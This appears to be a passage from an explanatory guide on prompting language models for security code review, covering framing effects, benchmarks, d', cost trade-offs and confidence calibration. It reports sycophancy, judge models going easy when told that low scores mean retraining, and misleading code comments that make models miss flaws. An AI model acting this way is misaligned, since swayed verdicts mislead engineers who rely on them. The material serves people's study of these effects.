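The result by Shahriar and colleagues may not generalise far, for two reasons. First, the models were poor at the task even with the neutral request. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 91% of the flawed functions and 91% of the safe ones, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged about 92% and 80%. A model that can hardly tell flawed functions from safe ones is bound to gain false alarms as fast as correct detections, but a better model might not. Second, the models had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, then explain it in ten words or fewer. Longer reasoning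 might have made some of them less sensitive to a leading request.

### Reassurance has more effect than alarm

The two statements about stakes had very different effects, though they look symmetrical. The table shows recall on the C and C++ functions.

| Model | Neutral request | Benefit of clearing safe code | Danger of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.3% | 54.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2% | 10.6% | 45.5% |
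| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 20.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.1% | 69.1% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 53.5% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 73.6% | 93.5% |

Mentioning the benefit of clearing safe code lowered recall by an average of 25.4 points across all eight models. Mentioning the danger of a breach lowered average recall by 0.2 points, although recall for individual models changed by up to 8 points in either direction. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate this work with breaches, so the warning adds nothing, whereas the wish to avoid delays gives them a new reason to answer "safe".

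*Context Over Content* describes a similar leniency in judge models, which are language models that grade other models' output. Three judges gave milder verdicts on the same responses when the prompt said that low scores would lead to the graded model being retrained.

The task cue showed the opposite pattern. Asking models to verify that code followed the guidelines lowered average recall by only 3.5 points, but asking them to identify violations raised it by 16.1. The published rates imply that the false positive rate rose even more, by about 20 points. The researchers acknowledge that these are different tasks, but an engineer could easily use either phrase for the same review.

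In a separate test on whole files, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, also found that reassurance had more effect. They gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones, including files with SQL injection flaws. Saying that a file contained a particular kind of flaw made little difference to most models, partly because five of the six already flagged over 95% of the vulnerable files. Saying that the file was free of that kind of flaw had these effects on three of the models:

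| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral → reassured | Repaired files flagged, neutral → reassured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% |

A milder suggestion that the code was secure moved the detection rates of the two Claude models by less than 2 points.

The detections that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 lost with the strong reassurance were mostly wrong claims about files that happened to be vulnerable. The researchers compared each detection with the actual repair to check whether it concerned the real flaw. The share that did rose from 42.4% with the neutral request to 58.5% with the strong reassurance for Sonnet 4.5, and from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus 4.5. The number of real flaws identified therefore rose slightly, from about 102 to 109 for Sonnet 4.5 and from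 about 128 to 135 for Opus 4.5. However, the reassurance named the flaw type, which may have helped the models find it. GPT-4o-mini didn't benefit from this hint and identified eight of the 247 flaws.

### Reversed and cancelling effects

All five open-weight models that Shahriar and colleagues tested reported more flaws when the author was a junior developer than when the author was an expert. For most of them, this was mainly because they reported fewer flaws for the expert, rather than more for the junior developer. Mistral Small 3's recall fell by 17.5 points for the expert and rose by 6 for the junior developer.

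GPT-5.2 showed the opposite effect, with recall of 94.0% for the expert's code and 89.6% for the junior developer's. Its recall also fell by 9 points when the request included a claim that an automated analysis had marked the code "vulnerable". Mistral Small 3's answers also moved against explicit verdicts, but they moved toward implied ones, with a recall gap of +21.6 points. The cause of these reversals is unknown.

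Some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts changed with the author's security background, even though its recall gap was under 1 point. When the junior developer replaced the expert, 12 flawed functions changed from "safe" to "vulnerable" and 15 changed the other way. Naming either author also raised recall from 73% to about 83% and the false positive rate from 63% to almost 80%. A buyer who compared only the two authors would miss these increases.

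Some of these cues might reasonably influence a careful reviewer. If a scanner is better than chance, its alert is evidence of a flaw. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at safe code would find nothing, so the false positive rate should not rise. That rules out alarming cues only making models check the code more closely, but a model could still be treating the alert as evidence, which would also increase both correct reports and false alarms. Even so, an engineer who mentions the alert and then treats the model's agreement as a second opinion is counting the same evidence twice.

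When a cue influences a model's verdict, the model's explanation probably won't reveal it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judge models chose between two responses labeled with their supposed authors. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" shifted the judges' choices by 18 points, but they almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

### The flaws most affected

Two members of Shahriar's team sorted the 14 most common types of flaw into two groups. Some types have a visible pattern, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Others require a reviewer to follow values through the program, for example to see whether a divisor can be zero. The table shows the average size of the recall gap in points, regardless of direction.

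| Cue | Flaws that require reasoning | Flaws with a visible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Earlier verdict | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| Task | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Stakes | 25.7 | 24.8 |

The researchers think models are less certain about flaws that take reasoning to find, so a small push is enough to change the verdict. Only the stakes cue affected both kinds of flaws almost equally, because the promise of fewer delays made models less likely to report even the obvious ones.

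Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how a model's uncertainty changes the effect of a user's opinion, though they used moral questions, not code. To see how consistent each model was, they asked it 21 times whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short stories was wrong. They then replayed an answer with and without a line in which the user gave the opposite opinion. Across ten models, the line's effect was about 40 points larger on stories where the model's answers had varied than on stories where they had all been the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten most uncertain stories and 17.5 points on the ones it had seemed sure of. A model that gives the same answer every time can therefore still be swayed by a leading request.

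### Asking the opposite question

A request can favour one answer even if it doesn't mention who wrote the work, what is at stake or an earlier verdict. "Is this function vulnerable?" and "Is this function safe?" require the same judgement, so a consistent model should answer yes to exactly one.

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judge models pairs of opposite questions about whether an answer was true, a text was toxic, a sentence was grammatical, or a response gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself least often, on 5.7% of the pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, contradicted itself on 66%, which is worse than answering at random.

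The Llama models tended to answer yes however the question was worded, while OpenAI's models leaned slightly towards no. A model that leans towards yes would report too many flaws if asked whether code is vulnerable and too few if asked whether it is safe.

Performance on one task poorly predicted performance on another. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar pairs and 71% of the toxicity pairs. None of the tasks involved code, so a company can't use these rates to estimate how often a model would contradict itself about the Flask function.

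Some requests take the answer for granted. "Where does this function allow SQL injection?" is written as if the function is known to be vulnerable. *FramingQA* (2026) tested questions with built-in assumptions and found that models gave inconsistent answers about the same facts. The study distinguishes this from giving in to a user, since the model may be reasoning from a false premise.

### Yielding to what the user believes

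A user who writes "I think this is SQL injection" reveals which answer they expect. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy", and training on human approval may encourage it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. The rates for the seven model families ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

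*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presented people's decisions to 102 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the person's initial leaning than against it, and the researchers found no upward trend over time.

Some recent models resist one obvious form of leading question. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Rephrasing "Is Luna the better choice?" as "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most older models agreed slightly more with the leading version.

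That resistance did not extend to other wordings. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement was 28 points below its neutral rate with "right?" but 48 points above it with this wording. Parikh concludes that the models are reacting to the form of the sentence, not to the user's having a preference. Both options in each decision were defensible, so agreeing was not a mistake. But a security team that tested a model with only one leading phrase could wrongly conclude that it resists them all.

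A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting itself rather than giving in. Huang and Zhang tested this on arithmetic problems with known answers. When the user objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the problem again. Under four of the six polite objections, the share of its replies with written calculations rose from 15% to 70–91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without any visible calculation, and when the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would make both models look sycophantic.

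The eleven models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whose judgments of the moral stories did not shift. The two studies of code used older models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the late-2026 evidence on leading requests comes from tests of opinions and arithmetic.

### Wording the request

The simplest precaution is to use a neutral question. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, leaving out the sentence about delays restored an average of 25 points of recall. However, there is no single neutral wording. When Parikh tried three neutral questions about the same decisions, average agreement was 31%, 48% and 71%. A company should therefore pick one wording, measure the model's error rates with it and keep using it.

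The request should leave out the answer the user expects. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. Sycophancy also increased with how certain the user sounded. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering worked more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic. The experiments didn't test this on code, but the rewording is easy to do. For example, "I'm sure this query is injectable" becomes "Can a visitor's input change the structure of this query?"

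A request should also leave out irrelevant context, such as the author's name or an earlier verdict. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested removing such context from a fuller request, which Shahriar and colleagues did not. People can exploit these effects by attaching misleading descriptions to unsafe code. Deleting the descriptions, commit messages and comments restored detection wherever that text had caused the model to miss the unsafe code. Telling a model to ignore such text is less reliable than deleting it.

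A model may need some context, such as which inputs come from strangers or what a change is supposed to do. Shahriar and colleagues suggest a compromise that nobody appears to have tested. The model would first judge the code's security without the author's description, then use the description to check whether the code does what it should.

A user can also ask the opposite question as a check and compare the answers:

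| "Is this function vulnerable?" | "Is this function safe?" | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Treat it as a report of a flaw |
| No | Yes | Treat it as a verdict of safe |
| Yes | Yes | Have an engineer examine the code |
| No | No | Have an engineer examine the code |

The two questions should go into separate conversations, because Huang and Zhang found that models tend to stick to an answer already in the conversation. Neither question should include the user's opinion, because in the same study, pressure from the user shifted some models towards the word "no" by as much as 26 points, whichever way the question was framed.

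Hwang and colleagues showed that asking a model opposite questions exposes contradictions in its answers, but they didn't test whether setting those cases aside makes the remaining verdicts more accurate. The check also can't detect an error that doesn't depend on the wording. If a model misreads the Flask function as joining the visitor's text to the query, it will answer that the function is vulnerable and that it is not safe. These answers are consistent, so the check won't flag them, but both are wrong.

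## Prompts that demand proof, and what they cost

Neutral wording avoids pushing a model towards one answer, but it doesn't make the model trace the visitor's text through the Flask function. Asking for proof might, because to explain how an attacker would use the flaw, the model has to show how the visitor's text gets into the SQL command. In the safe function, the text never gets there. AWS tested this kind of request on twelve models with its Deception Benchmark, the source of the Flask example.

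### How AWS built the benchmark

The benchmark has 14,822 pieces of code in 16 programming languages, covering more than 70 types of flaw. AWS counts 9,695 of them towards the score and mixes in the other 5,127 to make it harder for developers to tune a system to the test.

Of the scored samples, 6,988 come from sets in which a vulnerable and a safe version differ by one small fix. The other 2,707 show the same code under different deployment conditions. For example, the code may let an attacker make the server send requests to internal machines, but a network policy supplied with the code blocks those requests, so the model has to read both.

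AWS generated each sample, tested leading models on it and made it harder if they judged it correctly. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, notes that AWS left out samples that models could classify easily. All the code was new, so the models could not have memorised it.

Several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. If they disagreed, AWS compared that reasoning with the objection, and people reviewed the cases that remained unresolved. AWS repeated the process until reviewers disputed fewer than 3% of the scored samples. It never changed a disputed label. It moved the sample to the unscored group instead, so an error in this process could remove a good sample but not add a wrong label. People then checked 100 random scored samples and found no errors. By the rule of three, up to about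 3% of the labels could still be wrong.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed flaws

When asked only whether the code was vulnerable or safe, the models caught about 95–100% of the flaws but flagged 41–99% of the safe code as vulnerable. When asked for proof, they caught 56–93% of the flaws and flagged 10–64% of the safe code.

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct → proof | Flaws missed, direct → proof | Accuracy, direct → proof |
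|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% → 10.1% | 1.5% → 33.6% | 60.2% → 77.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% → 10.2% | 1.1% → 44.2% | 58.8% → 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% → 31.8% | 2.2% → 19.2% | 62.9% → 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% → 24.9% | 5.2% → 16.8% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% → 58.6% | 0.9% → 23.1% | 54.9% → 58.9% |

With either request, no model kept both its false positive rate and its rate of missed flaws below 10%. GPT-5.4 came close on false positives when asked for proof, but it missed a third of the flaws. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate than GPT-5.4 with both requests. AWS says the models did worse on samples that included deployment conditions, where they flagged the code without accounting for the network policy next to it.

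The extra misses probably occur because a model that can't construct an existing attack, such as one that takes several steps, may conclude that the code is safe. The "proof" is also only a written argument, since nobody ran the attacks. Running them would be a much stronger test.

### A moved threshold or better judgement

Asking for proof raised the accuracy of all twelve models, but that doesn't show that they understood the code better. It might only raise the threshold of suspicion at which a model reports a flaw, whereas an alarming request lowers it. Or asking for proof might improve the suspicion scores, so that flawed functions stand out more clearly from safe ones.

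Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a measure for separating these effects. It is called d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

```
d' = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)
```

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 84% about 1, and 16% about −1. The result, d', is the distance between the average suspicion scores of flawed and safe functions. A model that can't tell them apart has a d' of 0, however many functions it flags. If only the threshold moves, both rates change but d' stays the same.

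For two of the models in the table, the calculation is:

```
GPT-5.4, direct:        z(98.5%) − z(81.0%) = 2.17 − 0.88    = 1.29
GPT-5.4, proof:         z(66.4%) − z(10.1%) = 0.42 − (−1.28) = 1.70
Claude Opus 5, direct:  z(94.8%) − z(41.5%) = 1.63 − (−0.21) = 1.84
Claude Opus 5, proof:   z(83.2%) − z(24.9%) = 0.96 − (−0.68) = 1.64
```

GPT-5.4 became much more reluctant to report a flaw, but it also got better at telling flawed code from safe code. For Claude Opus 5, the request mostly changed the threshold for reporting a flaw. Its d' fell slightly, even though its accuracy rose by 2 points.

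Claude Sonnet 5 is the clearest case of a change in the threshold for reporting a flaw. Its d' was 1.35 with the direct request and 1.34 with the request for proof, but its accuracy was almost 12 points higher with the request for proof. When half the samples in a test set are flawed, a model with a given d' is most accurate if its two error rates are equal. With the direct request, Sonnet 5 had 75% false positives and 2% misses, so almost any prompt that made it more reluctant to report flaws would have raised its accuracy.

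The same calculation is possible for ten of the twelve models. Asking for proof raised d' for five of them, lowered it for four and left Sonnet 5's unchanged, and the average change was close to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's d' fell the most, from 0.93 to 0.52. The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large, missed 0.0% of the flaws when asked directly, and z is infinite at a recall of 100%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies d' to models' refusals of unsafe requests, avoids infinite values with a small correction to the counts. But at such extremes, a few samples can change the result considerably.

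A model needs a d' of at least 2.56 to get both error rates down to 10%. Opus 5 has the highest d' of the ten models, 1.84, which would put both error rates at about 18% with the best threshold. So under the usual assumptions, no prompt that only moves the threshold could get any of these models to AWS's minimum.

Those assumptions are that the suspicion scores of flawed and safe functions each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width. AWS's figures include only two results per model, which is too few to confirm this. If GPT-5.4's scores were about a quarter more spread out for flawed code than for safe code, a change in threshold alone would explain both of its results. Its gain in d' is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of better judgement.

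Language models don't always fit the theory either. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether changes meant to shift a model's threshold left its d' alone. The changes mainly moved the threshold, but they also changed d' by amounts too large to ignore. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both the threshold and the ability to discriminate. A difference as small as Opus 5's 0.2 could therefore come from the theory's imperfect fit.

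### What the benchmark leaves open

AWS kept samples because they fooled models, so the error rates are a poor guide to how models do on ordinary code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates of 15–46% for leading models on a different set of functions. Those rates are still too high for most uses, but well below the 41–99% on AWS's samples. Claude Opus 4.7, which was in both tests, flagged 85.5% of AWS's safe code when asked directly.

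The sample selection may also explain some of GPT-5.4's gain. If AWS used a direct question to choose the samples, it would have kept the safe code that models misjudge when asked directly, and any other request would then look better by comparison.

AWS also has a commercial interest, because it develops its own security tools and benefits if customers conclude that a general-purpose model isn't enough. Its own model, Amazon Nova 2 Lite, did worse than most of the others with both requests, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. But AWS keeps the labels secret to prevent memorisation, so outsiders can't check them.

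The twelve models AWS tested don't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model, and none had tools. AWS doubts that tools would solve the problem. An attack can be tested by running it, but no comparable test shows that code is safe, and AWS argues that asking the same model again only repeats its judgement. That argument is weaker when an agent can look up something missing from the prompt, such as how another file uses the function.

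### Changing only the prompting strategy

AWS compared two requests. *PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) compared five on 6,074 files from 1,000 CVEs, about half from before the repair and half from after it. It used five small open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer and kept all other settings the same.

The simplest request gave only the instruction. The second added two worked examples, and the third asked for step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning. The fourth, adaptive reasoning, told the model to reason at length only about complex code. The fifth ran the adaptive request five times and took the majority verdict (self-consistency).

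The table shows results for the two models whose recall varied most. The shares of safe files come from the published counts, with missing or unclear verdicts treated as no report.

| Request | CodeLlama: flawed files flagged | CodeLlama: safe files flagged | Gemma: flawed files flagged | Gemma: safe files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 86.5% | 89.3% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| With examples | 70.4% | 72.8% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
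| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.5% | 65.7% | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| Adaptive reasoning | 27.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Majority of five | 47.6% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 46.1% |

CodeLlama's recall fell from 86.5% to 27.9% when the researchers switched from the plain instruction to adaptive reasoning, but its precision stayed at 49.2%. They conclude that the choice of prompt works like a hidden decision threshold. The counts strongly support this. In 24 of the 25 combinations of model and prompt, d', which is 0 when a model can't tell the two classes apart, is between about −0.14 and 0.10. The exception is Gemma with examples, which had a d' of 0.29 and flagged only about 5% of all files.

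These models could hardly tell flawed files from repaired ones, so there was little ability for any prompt to bring out. Their poor results are partly due to the labels. A repair often changes several files, so some files labelled vulnerable may contain no flaw when read alone, and even an expert would score poorly on those.

Camarato and colleagues recommend prioritizing recall and an adjusted F1 score over precision, because precision barely changed. This is risky when a model's d' is near 0. A program that labeled every file vulnerable would have perfect recall and an F1 score of about 0.67, higher than any combination in their main experiment.

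The comparison is also weaker evidence about reasoning than the names of the requests suggest. In the main experiment, the models had to give the verdict on the first line and explain it afterwards, so the step-by-step reasoning came too late to affect the verdict. When the researchers moved the verdict to the end for a subset of 1,232 files, the share of missing or unclear verdicts rose from 9% to 33%. Answers were limited to 250 tokens, a few paragraphs at most, so some models may have run out of room before reaching a verdict.

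The results for voting are unstable too. In the main experiment, between 39% and 76% of files got no verdict, depending on the model. On the smaller subset, with the verdict still on the first line, fewer than 7% got no verdict for four of the five models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prompts move thresholds, but it doesn't reliably show which prompting strategy is best.

### Filtering the alarms of older tools

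Voting and step-by-step reasoning did better on an easier task, checking alarms that a static analyser had already raised, where the model starts with a specific claim about a specific line. *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models* (Wagner, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 403 alarms from the OWASP test programs, 275 of them real flaws and 128 false. The researchers gave each model three worked examples and asked it to reason first, then rate its agreement with the alarm from 0 to 10.

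The rating makes the threshold explicit. Alarms rated below it count as false, and the rest go to an engineer. The researchers wanted to remove as many false alarms as possible without discarding any real flaws. At the lowest threshold, 6 of 23 models discarded no real flaws. Llama 3.1 70B removed 111 of the 128 false alarms but also discarded some real flaws.

The right threshold differed widely between models. GPT-4o removed about 9% of the false alarms at the lowest threshold and 59% at the highest threshold that kept every real flaw. Running the request five times and combining the answers raised this to 62.5%, or 80 false alarms. Qwen2.5 32B also removed 80, and Phi-4 removed 76. The three models rejected partly different alarms, so discarding every alarm that any of them rejected would have removed 102 without losing a real flaw.

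The same method was less effective on 114 alarms from a real software project. Phi-4 removed 22 of the 65 false alarms and kept all 49 real flaws. GPT-4o removed 24 false alarms but also discarded one real flaw. The best threshold on these alarms was 2 for every model, while GPT-4o's best threshold on the test programs had been 6. If the company had kept the threshold of 6, GPT-4o might have discarded more real flaws.

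Wagner and colleagues also chose and tested each threshold on the same alarms, which makes the results look better than they would on new ones. Keeping all 49 flaws shows only that the loss rate is probably below 6%.

Tools can make a large difference to this job. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gave alarms to agents that could open other files. On C and C++ alarms from after its training cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4 working as an agent identified 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% when it answered a single plain prompt. The gain came mainly from following the code across files and working in several steps. Putting more code into the prompt helped less.

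This is evidence against AWS's doubts about tools, at least where the missing information is in another file. It isn't a direct test, because the AWS samples already include the relevant protection. Not every model benefited. DeepSeek did best without an agent on the OWASP programs. Xiong and Zhang warn that aggressively filtering out false alarms can suppress real flaws.

That loss varies between systems. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a group of agents that cut false alarms from 560 to 64 and reduced recall by 3.1%. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at a company, the best method removed 94–98% of false alarms. With DeepSeek, its recall was 0.86, so it lost about one real bug in seven.

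Errors in the tool's output can also affect a filter. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave models true and false notes about the same C and C++ functions. A false note saying a necessary check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. A false note saying a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

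Telling the models to treat the reassuring notes as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new functions. Having the model check each note in a separate request, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model gained about half as much, a gain that could have been chance. A company that feeds an analyser's output to a model should therefore check the analyser's assurances as well as its alarms.

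### Choosing an operating point from the costs

An operating point is the pair of error rates that a model has with a particular prompt and threshold. The best one depends on how common flaws are and what each error costs. With b for the base rate, the expected cost per function is:

```
Cost = b × (share of flaws missed) × (cost of a miss)
     + (1 − b) × (false positive rate) × (cost of a false alarm)
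```

Suppose a company has 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* puts the time to check an alarm by hand at 10–20 minutes, so we assume each false alarm takes 15 minutes. The table uses AWS's error rates and compares two possible values for the hours of work a missed flaw might cause.

| Option | False alarms | Flaws missed | Total cost if a miss costs 20 hours | Total cost if a miss costs 100 hours |
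|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 802 | 0.15 | 203 | 215 |
| GPT-5.4, proof | 100 | 3.36 | 92 | 361 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 411 | 0.52 | 113 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 5, proof | 247 | 1.68 | 95 | 230 |
| No review at all | 0 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |

If a missed error wastes 20 hours, asking GPT-5.4 for proof loses the least time overall, while giving it the direct request is slightly worse than no review. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, Claude Opus 5 with the direct request loses the least time, even though it raises four times as many false alarms as GPT-5.4 does when asked for proof.

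For Opus 5, asking for proof saves about 41 hours of checking compared with the direct request, but misses 1.16 more flaws. The two requests are therefore equally good if missing a flaw is as bad as losing about 35 hours. A flaw that exposes customers' data could easily do more harm than that, so the direct request may be better for code that handles such data, and the request for proof better for less sensitive code.

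A company should replace AWS's error rates with those from its own trial. The calculation also assumes that engineers check every report properly, even when most are false.

Two prompts give only two operating points. A rating from 0 to 10, as in the alarm-filtering study, gives the company several more to choose from without changing the prompt. *Represented but misread* gives reason to doubt that a model told how rare flaws are would adjust its own threshold correctly. When the researchers changed the stated share of one answer from 20% to 80%, models with only pretraining shifted their judgements by 6–51% of the correct amount. Two models with further training shifted theirs too far, and how far depended on the wording.

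## Signals from the model itself: confidence and repeated answers

If every verdict came with a confidence score, a company could accept the verdicts with high scores and send those with low scores to an engineer. Several methods produce such a score from the probabilities the model computes, its assessment of its own answer, or the differences between repeated answers. These methods don't require testing the answer or asking a second reviewer.

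### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the picked tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks with every token, so a long answer would nearly always look less certain than a short one. Researchers therefore often take logarithms and average them over the n tokens, a measure that *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) calls normalised log-probability:

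```
Score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n
```

The average still depends on the wording. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi point out in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" get different scores although they state the same fact.

Wording is less of a problem when the answer is a one-word verdict. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) calculate confidence from the probabilities of the permitted answers alone. If the model gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, its confidence in "vulnerable" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

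For longer answers, Xie and colleagues have the model judge its own work. After the model writes an answer, a second request shows it that answer and asks whether it is correct, yes or no. The confidence score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". An older version of this method, called P(True), uses the raw probability.

Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal token probabilities, but users can still ask a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates this rating like any other text, so the wording of the request may influence it. In tests of the open model Qwen2.5-14B, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a positive correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities in 15 of 16 settings.

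A majority vote over repeated answers (self-consistency) can also give a score, which is the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten reviews of the Flask function report SQL injection, that verdict scores 70%.

The last method reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while they process text. Researchers record the activations for many questions with known answers and train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the model's answer is right. A trained probe needs only one answer from the model, but it requires access to the activations, which a customer has only if the model is open-weight.

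### Calibration and ranking

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort its answers into bands of similar confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

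```
ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |mean confidence − share right|
```

Suppose a model gives ten verdicts with 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten with 60% confidence, of which six are right:

```
ECE = 10/20 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 10/20 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10
```

Its confidence is off by 10 points on average. The result depends partly on where the researchers draw the bands.

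A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding which verdicts to check. If half its verdicts are right and it gives 50% confidence to all of them, its ECE is 0, but the wrong verdicts have the same confidence as the right ones. The AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The 20 verdicts above have an AUROC of only 0.55, because the wrong ones are spread almost evenly over the two bands.

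Some studies instead use the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², with an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score improves with both accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't measure either one alone.

### How well leading models judge themselves

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give its estimate for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's estimates added up to about 54 expected solutions, but it solved only nine.

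| Stated chance of success | Problems | Mean stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513, so the stated chances were off by 51 points on average. But the AUROC was 0.714, so a mathematician could still have used the model's ranking of the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. This comparison is rough because there were only nine successes, and two arguments accounted for five of them. The model was often overconfident because it treated a plausible first step as a proof. For the one problem to which it gave a 90% chance, it found a reduction to a set of inequalities but could not prove them.

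Predicting success before starting is probably harder than judging a finished answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured models' confidence after they had filled gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, but some other models were usually off by 70–90 points. When GPT-5.2 chose the highest confidence level, its calibration error was under one point. Gemini 3.1's error at that level was 12 points, so trusting only top ratings would have been safer with GPT-5.2, even though the two models had the same overall error.

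ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on arithmetic, moving objects, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103. A person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the newest from Google. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

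Training accounts for part of these differences. Xie and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning worsens calibration because it raises the probability of any answer that earns slightly more reward, until the model is almost certain to give that answer. When they trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate correct answers, including its own, its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

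### Semantic entropy

Self-consistency looks only at the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses all the answers and measures how widely they spread over different meanings. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), it became known as a way to detect hallucinations through a 2024 paper in Nature. The calculation has three steps:

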